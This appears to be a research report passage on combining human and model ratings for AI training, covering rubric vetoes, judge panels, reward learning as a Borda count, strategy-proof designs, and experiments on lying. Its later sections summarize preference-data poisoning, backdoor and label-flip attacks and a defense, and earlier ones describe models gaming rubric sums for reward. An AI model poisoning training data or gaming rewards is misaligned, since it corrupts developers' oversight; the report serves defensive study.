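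| | Criterion 1 (0.5) | Criterion 2 (0.3) | Criterion 3 (0.2) | Score | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No | 0.5 | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | No |

The average is 0.67, so the response passes, although two of the three raters think it should fail. It also passes, with a perfect score, if each criterion is decided by majority vote. If Rater 2 cares about the outcome, they can make the response fail by voting no on criterion 1, which lowers the average to 0.5. In the panel of ten, the one false ballot that moved the average from 0.63 to 0.56 would also reverse the decision. Averaging therefore offers little protection against manipulation when a response is close to the cut-off.

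The rule that He and colleagues use is the strictest possible cut-off, since one missed criterion fails the response. It is also sensitive to honest grading mistakes. If a response meets all ten criteria and the grader judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, the response passes only about 60% of the time.

Other schemes compute a weighted sum and then let certain criteria override it. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by a zero-or-one score for each of several criteria meant to catch cheating, so one violation reduces the whole reward to zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for every positive criterion. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, is milder, because breaking a strict criterion gives a penalty score to only one dimension of the rubric.

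A model grader gives the answers in these schemes, so there is no panel to disagree. If a developer put the veto criteria to people, the order of the steps would matter a great deal. Suppose that one rater of three thinks a response breaks veto *A*, another thinks it breaks veto *B*, and the third sees no violation:

| How the developer combines the answers | Share of its score the response keeps |
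|---|---|
| Majority vote on each veto | 100% |
| Multiply the shares of raters who see no violation | 44% |
| Apply the vetoes to each rater's score, then average | 33% |
| Majority vote on whether any veto applies | 0% |

This is the problem of Pettit's court, which denied a retrial that two of three judges supported. Taking a majority vote on each veto separately again helps an attacker who wants a harmful response to get through. But if a single objection were enough for a veto, one rater could reduce any response's score to zero.

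Glaese and colleagues used a softer version when Sparrow chose among several candidate responses. They multiplied its 23 rule scores together and took the 23rd root. If a response has a 1% chance of having followed one rule and certainly follows the rest, its ordinary mean is 0.96, but its geometric mean is 0.82. The same judgments about rules were averaged in training but acted as a partial veto when Sparrow selected its answers. Mu and colleagues also multiply probabilities, to estimate how likely a response is to be ideal. Five propositions with a probability of 90% each give only 59% before the method rescales the result.

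### Adding up the answers or grading the whole rubric

Developers have a reason to adopt vetoes despite these problems. Weighted sums resist a single dishonest rater, but the model in training can exploit them by collecting points for easy criteria while missing the one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this on medical questions by editing an untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

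The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with several ways of combining the criteria. They measured coverage (the score on detailed criteria like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on physician-written criteria held out from training). The last row uses rewritten groups of criteria, each with a clause that cancels the group's credit for a specified failure.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
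|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The criteria in the middle three rows have identical wording, so the difference comes from how the judge's answers are combined. Shorter responses don't explain the difference, since halving the length limit raised appropriateness only to 27.1. Every trained model still scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained one, and a language model did the scoring rather than clinicians. The effect also varies by subject. Regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points in science, and in writing the plain sum improved appropriateness.

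Strict vetoes may not be necessary to get the benefit. A version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, about the same as the all-or-nothing version. Partial credit also helps developers who worry about dishonest raters, because it leaves fewer points at which one false answer can change the whole score.

Giving a single score for the whole rubric is close to verdict-based voting, except that the judge reads a list of reasons first. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with this method. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained on overall scores from a judge without a rubric scored 23.9%. The score was 32.0% with a rubric that a model had written unaided, and 35.9% when the rubric's author could consult a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues add that fixed weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle.

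Reading the whole rubric at once doesn't seem to help by itself. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models judge criteria one at a time and then all together, with a separate answer for each criterion both times. They compared both sets of answers with those of Jev, a cheaper model that returns only probabilities, in 27 tests of accuracy. The language models differed significantly from Jev in eight tests when they judged criteria one at a time and in seven when they judged them together. Judging one at a time cost roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Together, the studies suggest that the harm comes from adding up separate answers after the judge has given them, though they used different tasks and measured different things.

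Separate answers about each reason remain useful for finding errors. *Autorubric* (2026) tested model judges and found a recall of 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity, a gap that overall scores would have hidden. A developer who asks only for the overall score would also find it harder to notice tampering with the judgments about one reason.

### People who influence a model grader

When a model does the grading, a person can't vote on each response but may still influence the labels used to calibrate the grader. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 responses themselves and rewrote the grader's instructions by hand until its answers matched their labels. Of these responses, 132 concerned requests that the model should flatly refuse. One false label would affect less than 1% of those 132, but if it led the researchers to reword an instruction, the new wording would apply to every response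 the grader judged afterward. He and colleagues trained their grader on people's judgments of individual criteria, which creates a similar opportunity for manipulation. Neither study tested what a dishonest labeler could achieve.

Majority votes on premises can also return at this stage. In the HealthBench data that Rao and Callison-Burch used to check their judges, the answer most human raters gave on each criterion counts as correct. If a developer tunes a grader to such labels, one rater can decide a label when the vote is close, and the grader may then apply that rater's reading to cases no person sees.

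Overall verdicts can have a similar effect on the weights. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits the weights of a 329-item rubric to rankings of whole responses. In the paper's experiments, the model being trained supplied the rankings, but people could supply them instead. A person could then reduce the weight of accuracy by repeatedly ranking inaccurate responses first, without ever answering a question about accuracy.

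Labels have limited influence on a grader. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, asked three examiners and 26 language models to grade the same answers to Thai bar-exam questions. The official rules don't cover answers that reach the correct conclusion but omit a decisive statute. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the lenient range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. A developer who picks the grader that agrees best with this panel will therefore get the majority's reading. But if one lenient examiner had graded strictly instead, whether honestly or not, the developer would have had no consistently strict model to pick. Rewriting the grader's instructions might have worked better. This evidence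 comes from only a few contested answers.

### Panels of model judges

Using several model judges gives limited protection against error because the judges are often wrong on the same questions. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been. On one set of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, all nine judges were wrong 51 times, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap, even with access to the correct answers.

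Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in rubric grading. They checked how the language models had answered the criteria on which Jev was most confidently wrong. When the models judged one criterion at a time, 96.0% of their answers repeated Jev's mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. When the models read the whole rubric, the share was 96.8%. Taking the median of several judges never clearly improved on the most accurate judge.

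A phrase that misleads one model judge will probably mislead several, so an attacker who wants a bad response to pass may not have to mislead each judge separately. Calculations for human panels count each member as a separate rater, but counting nine model judges this way would greatly overstate the protection against manipulation.

The rule for combining the judges' scores still matters. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses three model judges to score legal consultations and takes the median. If one judge comes from the same company as the model under test, the researchers exclude it and average the other two scores. This guards against favoritism but gives each remaining judge more influence. If the three scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the most generous judge gives zero instead, the median falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If only the judges at 0.6 and 0.7 remain, the same change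 lowers the average from 0.65 to 0.30. The median of three scores limits the effect of one faulty judge, but if two judges share the same error, the median will reflect it.

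## Proofs about strategic raters in reward learning

Developers still use comparisons of whole responses alongside rubrics, and raters give only verdicts in these comparisons. Verdict-based voting protects the developer from outcome-oriented raters only on a single yes-or-no question, whereas a reward model has to rank many responses at once.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that standard reward learning on the pooled labels of many raters ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate.

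The reason lies in the condition that the best-fitting scores must satisfy. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of raters who prefer response *y* to response *z*. As before, *r* is the fitted score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Then for every response *y*,

average over *z* of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over *z* of P(y ≻ z).

The right side is the Borda count of *y*, written as a share. The left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for *y*, which rises with the score of *y*. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation back through Bradley and Terry to Zermelo.

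The theorem describes an ideal case in which the developer has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and the reward model can give any response any score. A small penalty on large scores ensures that a best fit exists even when one response loses every comparison.

Suppose five raters compare three replies to the cleaning-products question. Reply *x* is a full list of dangerous mixtures, *y* is a short warning, and *z* is gibberish. Three raters rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, and two rank them *y*, *x*, *z*.

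| | Points for *x* | Points for *y* | Points for *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two raters report *y*, *z*, *x* | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The two raters make the short warning win by pretending to prefer gibberish to the full list. They compare *x* with *y* honestly both times and lie only about *x* and *z*. This works for the same reason that Rater 3 could change *c* by lying about *b*. The Borda count violates independence, because the order of *x* and *y* depends on how raters compare each of them with *z*. After the lie, the fitted score of *y* is about 0.31 higher than that of *x*, so the reward model predicts that raters choose *y* over *x* 58% of the time, although three of the five labels on that pair favor *x*.

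Social choice theorists have long known that the Borda count gives voters an incentive to lie in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have the same incentive.

Including bad responses gives each dishonest rater more influence over the result. Suppose that 60 of 101 raters prefer *x* to *y*, the other 41 prefer *y*, and everyone ranks both above twenty worthless responses. Response *x* leads by 19 points. If just one of the 41 ranks *x* below all twenty, *x* loses 20 points and *y* wins. (This is an original calculation.) This manipulation requires one rater to compare *x* with every worthless response, but real raters see only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

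Developers can block both lies by reducing each pair to a majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this step turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In both examples, *x* still wins all its contests after the lie. But Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to the Copeland rule, so other lies can succeed.

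Actual reward models are also more restricted than the theorem assumes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A score proportional to that feature can rank the responses only by increasing or decreasing value, so the middle response never comes first, even if every rater likes it best. The paper does not consider strategic raters, so it does not show whether such distortions increase or reduce what raters gain by lying.

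### When the same lie backfires

The two raters gain only if the developer uses the scores to find the best response. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead study a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses, picking each with the probability that the fitted scores imply. They prove that if the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, standard reward learning is worth as much to every rater as a lottery that, for each choice, draws one rater at random and follows that rater's label.

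If each pair of replies in the five-rater example comes up equally often, honest labels lead this model to pick *x* in 8 of 15 choices and *y* in 7. After the lie, it picks *x* in 6, *y* in 7 and *z* in 2. The lie replaces some full lists with gibberish without making the short warning more common. Both liars prefer the full list to gibberish, so they are worse off.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that no rater gains by lying if a separate vote settles each choice, an extra vote for a response never hurts it, and a rater's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each choice. Standard reward learning approaches a voting rule of this kind as the random noise in raters' labels disappears.

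Real training falls between the two cases. Reinforcement learning trains the model toward high-scoring responses, and stronger optimization brings the result closer to picking the Borda winner. Together, the two theorems suggest that labels that are safe from manipulation under weak optimization can become open to it under strong optimization.

However, the lottery can produce an arbitrarily small share of the best achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most people lean slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited welfare loss in four sets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who compared language-model responses, but some of those people would have done better if the model had chosen at random.

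### One strategic rater among many

A developer who records which rater gave which label can do more than pool them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what such a developer can achieve when raters are strategic. Their model has these parts:

- A list of *d* numbers, φ, describes the features of each response.
- Each of *k* raters has private weights θᵢ and values a response at θᵢ · φ, the weighted sum of its features.
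- Each rater labels *n* pairs that the developer chose in advance. The labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- A strategic rater picks false weights and labels the pairs as a person with those weights would.
- Raters care about how well the trained model's responses score on their true weights. The developer wants to maximize the average of these values, called social welfare.

A method is strategy-proof if honest labeling gives each rater the highest expected value, whatever the others submit.

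Existing methods fail this test. For example, suppose a method estimates each rater's weights and picks the response with the highest total value. Two raters have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two possible responses have features (½, ½) and (¾, 0). The first response has a total value of 1 and the second ¾, so honest labels lead the method to pick the first, which Rater 1 values at ½. If Rater 1 labels as though the second feature were harmful, with weights (1, −1), the first response's apparent total falls to ½. The method then picks the second response, which Rater 1 values at ¾ and Rater 2 at 0.

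Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where the damage is far worse. With eleven raters, ten value response A at almost 1 each and response B at 0, while the eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. Response B also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh rater claims to care about that feature ten times as strongly as the others care about anything, and the method picks B. This rater gains 0.01, while total welfare drops from about 10 to 0.01.

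A rater who only chooses the better of two options can still exaggerate in this way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people with strong preferences label more consistently, so a rater can fake a strong preference by labeling with perfect consistency. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would stop the eleventh rater's lie but not the lie in the two-rater example. Both examples concern methods designed for raters with diverse preferences, not the pooled method described earlier.

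### Why full protection can cost almost everything

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. With ten raters, the guarantee is at most 10%. The proof turns elections into rating tasks:

1. Take any election with *k* voters and several candidates. Make each candidate a response to one prompt, and give each response a feature that no other response has.
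2. Give each rater a value of 1 for their favorite response, just under 1 for their second choice, and almost 0 for the rest.
3. A strategy-proof training method would now also be a strategy-proof voting rule. By Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, it must either obey one rater or allow at most two responses ever to win.
4. Suppose it obeys one rater. Let everyone else's favorite be that rater's second choice, and let everyone else rank that rater's favorite last. The method picks a response worth 1 in total, when another was worth almost *k*.
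5. Suppose instead that only two responses can ever win. If every rater dislikes both, welfare is close to zero.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because a strategy-proof lottery can only mix rules of these two kinds. If every rater has a different favorite but all share a second choice, the lottery will usually pick a response that only one rater likes.

This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose little. The proof also requires a prompt with many possible responses. If the model only chooses between two, as in the work of Wojtowicz and colleagues, an ordinary majority vote on each choice can be strategy-proof, so the method doesn't have to obey one rater. That doesn't guarantee good welfare, since the lottery in their work can still lose almost all of it.

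### Taking the median of each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the bound by adding an assumption about the features. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable):

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's labels.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labels. The region shrinks as the rater labels more pairs.
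3. Pick one point from each rater's region and take the median feature by feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of points to get the set of all plausible medians.
4. Judge each policy (a way for the model to respond) by the plausible median that makes it look worst.
5. Choose the policy that looks best by this cautious standard.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that rater *i* can gain by lying is

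C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and κᵢ is larger when the pairs that the rater labeled reveal less about the policies the developer might choose. Raters can still gain a little, but the limit on their gain roughly halves each time the number of labels per rater quadruples. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not calculate the constant, so a developer can't work out from the theorem how many labels are enough.

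The assumption is that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, so the achievable averages fill a box. For example, the model must be able to combine any level of warmth with any level of use of examples. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. A rater who wants more warmth can influence only the sign of the median, and a false report can only change it in the wrong direction. Raters may still exaggerate, but this doesn't harm welfare as long as they don't reverse a sign. The small remaining incentive to lie comes from errors in estimating the weights.

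The assumption rules out the elections in the earlier proof, where choosing one response means giving up the special features of all the others. It also rules out many real trade-offs, such as between brevity and detail, or between answering a question about poisons fully and giving a poisoner no help.

The algorithm also has a bound on lost welfare. One part of the bound shrinks as the panel grows. The other grows in proportion to *k* but shrinks with √n, so if the panel doubles, each rater must provide about four times as many labels to keep that part steady.

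The first part relies on the median weight being close to the average weight in a large panel, which isn't true if opinion is lopsided. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose 80 of 100 users give this information a weight of −0.1 and 20 give it a weight of +1. The average is +0.12, so including the information is better for welfare, but the median is −0.1, so the algorithm would leave it out. Adding more users in the same proportions would not change that.

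### Separate features and linked premises

None of these models includes premises that together settle a verdict. Their implications for premise-based voting are therefore inferences from two separate sets of theorems, not published results.

A median or majority vote on each feature is safe for the same reason that premise-based voting is safe with reason-oriented raters. A rater who values each feature separately only loses by misreporting one. An outcome-oriented rater doesn't value the premises separately. Rater 3, for example, doesn't mind if the panel accepts *a* or *b*, as long as it doesn't accept both. No fixed weights on *a* and *b* can represent this preference, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

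Making the verdict a third feature doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model states a finding on each premise and then answers or refuses. Count yes as +1 and no as −1, and let the raters have these weights:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Rater 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Median if Rater 3 reports −1 on *b* | 2 | −1 | −1 |

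The connection rule allows four combinations: accept both premises and answer, or reject at least one and refuse. Accepting both and answering scores highest under the honest medians, at 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, but Rater 3 values that result at −2. If Rater 3 reports −1 on *b*, the highest-scoring combination is to accept *a*, reject *b* and refuse, which Rater 3 values at 0. Rater 3 therefore gains by telling the same lie as in the original panel.

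If the model could set all three features independently, honest medians would lead it to accept both premises and still refuse. Rater 3 would value that result at 4, and the lie would reduce that value to 0. So the box assumption protects the vote from manipulation only by letting the model contradict its own policy. A developer faces the same choice under Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem, because a vote on each proposition is safe from manipulation if the answers don't have to be consistent with each other.

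In practice, developers pool labels that different raters gave for different reasons. In a dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied, raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels gave the harmful answer the higher score 4% of the time, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

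They reduced this to 13% with a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response and judges the response by a score near the bottom of that range. This gives a minority with strong objections a soft veto over responses that most raters like. Dishonest objectors would probably have the same power, but the researchers did not test this.

### Charging raters for their influence

Another approach is to make lying expensive. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups, such as departments of a company, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and its reward model, and the developer trains the shared model for the highest total value while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. If the groups pay nothing, they nearly always have a reason to lie. For example, a group that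 values every response, but some more than others, can gain by understating the value of its least favorite.

Sun and colleagues remove this incentive by adapting a standard device from auction theory, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment. Each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. Suppose Rater 1 values an answer to a request at $3, while Raters 2 and 3 would each lose $2 if the model answered. If all three report honestly, the model refuses. If Rater 1 claims an answer is worth $5, the model answers, but Rater 1 must pay the $4 that the others lose and ends up $1 worse off.

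Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted humor. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. With payments, honest reporting was best for a group in every case they tried. Calculating the exact payments takes a lot of computation because the developer must retrain the model once for each group, leaving that group out. They suggest using saved checkpoints or shorter training runs instead, though checkpoints weaken the guarantee and shorter runs can produce negative payments.

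*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) applies the same principle to individual raters. It suggests that a government agency could impose the charge as a tax, or that an AI company could impose it through negative payments. Paid annotators might well refuse a job where they can be charged for their answers.

Payments may not deter a rater with a large stake outside the scheme. A marketer who expects to earn $100 if the model answers will pay $4. If the scheme lets raters claim any amount, the marketer can buy the verdict without lying. Sun and colleagues limit both the values that a group can report and its size, so their proof doesn't cover a stake above those limits.

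Second, these payments make people report honestly what they want, but not what they believe. A developer who needs to know whether two chemicals give off a toxic gas can't find out by learning which rater would pay the most for the answer "yes".

Auction designers sometimes instead train the auction rule, penalizing it whenever a simulated participant gains by lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that the simulated participants can miss the most profitable lies, so the trained rule may be easier to manipulate than it looks.

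### Giving accurate raters more weight

Beliefs about facts are easier to reward when the truth eventually comes out. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a scheme in which raters state the probability that one response is better than another. The developer averages the answers using a weight for each rater, releases the updated model, and observes which response customers actually prefer. Each rater's weight then changes:

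new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α controls how strongly the scheme punishes errors. Squared error rewards honesty. A rater who believes that customers will prefer a response with a probability of 70% expects an error of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Hao and Duan prove that honest reports maximize a rater's expected total weight. They also show that over many rounds the scheme becomes about as accurate as the best single rater, while a plain average need not.

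The proof assumes that raters want only weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about what the trained model does. Which rules are safe depends on what raters want. Hao and Duan find that even the median fails when raters want only influence, because each rater tries to guess what the others will report in order to be the median.

An interested rater could accept a small loss of weight in exchange for a useful lie. With 100 raters, 100 rounds and 50 comparisons in each round, the value of α that Hao and Duan recommend is about 0.2. A lie about one comparison then reduces the rater's weight by at most 0.4%, starting in the next round. A marketer, for example, could answer honestly for months and lie only about the product they sell.

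The scheme also needs an outcome to check answers against. Developers can often establish whether a claim was accurate, but they can't tell from customers' choices whether a stranger had a legitimate reason to ask about toxic gas.

When no such outcome exists, developers can use their own judgment as the standard. Coyne reports that OpenAI screened annotators for its InstructGPT models by how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. This probably screens out careless applicants, but it is a weaker defense against applicants who want to influence the models, because they can give the answers the researchers expect until they are hired.

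## Experiments on strategic voters and corrupted training ratings

The proofs show when a rater gains by giving a false answer, but only experiments can show how many raters would do so and how much their answers would change a trained model. Economists have paid volunteers to sit on committees and counted how often they lied. Computer scientists have corrupted some of the ratings in a dataset, trained a model on the whole dataset and measured how much the model changed.

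The experiments cover three kinds of false rating. Random error comes from careless or mistaken raters, and much of it cancels out. In malicious flipping, an attacker reverses labels to push the model toward some behavior, whatever the attacker thinks of the responses. Strategic misreporting comes from raters like Rater 3, who have an opinion about the case but misreport it because the rule then gives an outcome they prefer.

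### Lying about evidence in a committee

No published experiment appears to have paid people to vote on the premises of a verdict they cared about. The closest substitute is *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2016), which studied committees of three students in Bonn. Each committee guessed whether a hidden jar was red or blue. Before the vote, each member privately saw one ball, whose color matched the jar's 70% of the time, and then announced a color to the others.

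Each member also had a favorite color, which the others knew. A member who favored red earned 160 points if the committee correctly chose red, 40 if it correctly chose blue and 10 if it chose wrongly. Such members did best if the committee chose red whenever at least one of the three balls was red, so they could gain by announcing "red" after seeing a blue ball. This false announcement resembles a false judgment on a premise, because it gives the committee a false reason for a verdict.

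In all, 192 students made announcements, over 20 rounds each. After seeing a ball of the color they did not favor, they lied at these rates:

| Position in the committee | False announcements |
|---|---|
| All three members favor the same color | 10.2% |
| Mixed committee, member of the majority | 14.9% |
| Mixed committee, member of the minority | 21.9% |

When the ball was their favorite color, they announced the other color at most 1% of the time, so few of the false announcements were mistakes. About 17% of students consistently lied, and the vast majority consistently told the truth. Standard game theory predicted far more lying by minority members, enough to make their announcements uninformative. The other members trusted minority announcements about as much as any others, so the lies worked.

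Students in like-minded committees also had a reason to lie. Most members voted for whichever color the group announced more often, although their payoffs justified choosing their favorite color on weaker evidence. If the others voted this way, a false announcement raised the liar's expected earnings by about seven euro cents (calculated for this report from the payoffs).

If raters misreport premises at similar rates, small panels are at much greater risk than large ones. In the cleaning-products panel, Rater 2 and Rater 3 can each turn an answer into a refusal alone. If each independently does so 17% of the time, the model refuses 31% of the time. In the panel of 101 where each premise passes by 71 votes to 30, if 17% of the 60 raters who want a refusal misreport, that is about ten people, or five on each premise, which is well short of the 21 needed to defeat one.

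These estimates may be too low. Members of the Bonn committees could ignore an announcement when they voted, but a false answer under premise-based voting always counts. The students also judged only one fact, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they accept one premise and reject another.

Well-meaning raters may misreport less than the theory predicts. To see when misreporting would help, a rater who wants the correct verdict sometimes has to reason about the case in which their vote is decisive. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) describes Esponda and Vespa's experiment on this reasoning, in which only 22% of subjects voted strategically when everyone voted at once, but 76% did when they voted after the others. Keeping ballots hidden until everyone has voted therefore probably prevents much of this misreporting. It does less to stop outcome-oriented raters who want a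 refusal, because they can misreport without this reasoning.

### Why people pass up profitable lies

There is much more evidence on lying outside committees. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher report. No one else can tell whether a particular report is false, but researchers can compare the whole group's reports with what honest reporting would produce.

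The average report was 0.234 on a scale where 0 is the average for an honest group and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum. If a die paid $1 per dot, people would claim about $4.10 on average, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed a six. They gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The 0.234 average doesn't mean that 23% of people lied, since some people claim a five instead of a six.

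Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 hardly changed the reports. However, *The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments with a wider range of designs, found that dishonesty depends on the size of the reward and the effects on other people. Raters who resist a small bribe may therefore still accept a large one. The meta-analysis also found less dishonesty in field studies than in laboratory studies.

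Abeler and colleagues also ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people don't lie more. When the share of draws that paid the higher amount rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get it rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to a common outcome arouses less suspicion. People also lied less when the experimenters could see the true draw. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

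A rater who lies about a premise risks little damage to their reputation, because honest people disagree about whether a request has a legitimate purpose, and Rater 3's false ballot is logically consistent. Lying about premises could therefore be more common than lying about dice rolls.

### Choosing a voting rule for its result

People can also influence a verdict by choosing how the group votes. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon asked 1,092 people how a seven-member committee should decide, based on two criteria, whether to move an employee to a new job. The committee faced a doctrinal paradox because it would move the employee if members voted on each criterion but not if they voted on the overall profile.

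When the job was desirable, 50% to 52% of participants preferred voting on the criteria, depending on how often the two criteria coincided. When nobody wanted the job, only 35% to 42% did. People leaned toward the rule more favorable to the employee, but the job's desirability explained less than 2% of the variation in their preferences. How simple they found each rule explained 16%, and they generally found verdict-based voting simpler.

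Bonnefon's *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* reports two later experiments in which framing the same kind of problem positively or negatively reversed participants' preferences. The committees were hypothetical and their members' judgments were fixed, so these studies did not measure misreporting. They do suggest that a developer should choose the rule before seeing the ratings. Otherwise, a team that wants a model to refuse less could choose premise-based voting for that reason and sincerely believe it had chosen on principle.

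### Why campaigners differ from paid students

The students in Bonn cared about the color of a jar only because the experimenters paid them to, whereas a campaigner joins a rating scheme because they care about its verdicts. This difference also matters for the lying experiments. Abeler and colleagues excluded studies in which people could decide whether to take part after learning the rules, so their average describes people who did not join in order to lie.

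A campaigner may also feel less guilty about a false rating that seems to serve a good cause, and an anonymous rater has little reputation to lose. The laboratory rates are therefore a rough guide to a hired panel whose members mildly prefer one verdict. On a platform that anyone can join, the share of dishonest raters depends on who signs up, which experiments on students cannot predict. A developer of such a platform should plan for raters who have a stake in the outcome and lie whenever it helps them.

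### Reversing labels in a training set

Experiments on corrupted training data don't test raters' motives, because the researchers decide which ratings are false. *SAFER* (2025) cites early work from 2024 in which corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger in the prompt sets off, and another study in which reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), tests with the 2024 benchmark PoisonBench showed that the effect grows with the logarithm of the corrupted share, so the first few false ratings do disproportionate damage.

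These experiments measure the harm an attacker could do after gaining access to the ratings, not how likely anyone is to gain that access. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies attacks on image generators, acknowledges that it assumes the attacker has access to crowdsourced raters. The attacker in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) is closer to a dishonest annotator, since they can reverse labels in an existing dataset but can't add new comparisons.

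*SAFER* notes that most of the earlier studies demonstrated weaknesses without developing remedies. More recently, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested a defense for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their defense uses a mathematical property of DPO in simple models. Write *v* for the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected response, *z* for how strongly the model currently favors the preferred one, and β for a fixed setting. The comparison's contribution to the training gradient, which determines how the model changes, is then:

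- β(σ(z) − 1)v if the label is honest
- βσ(z)v if an attacker has reversed it

The two differ by βv, which doesn't depend on *z*, so the developer can calculate before training how much damage each reversal would do. The developer doesn't know which labels are false, but can delete or down-weight the comparisons where a false label would do the most damage.

Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels on 160,000 comparisons. They call this a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far each trained model's choices ended up from those of a model trained on clean labels, where zero means no difference:

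| Labels reversed | No trimming | Riskiest comparisons deleted | Riskiest comparisons given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the largest possible effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Those that push the model toward a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

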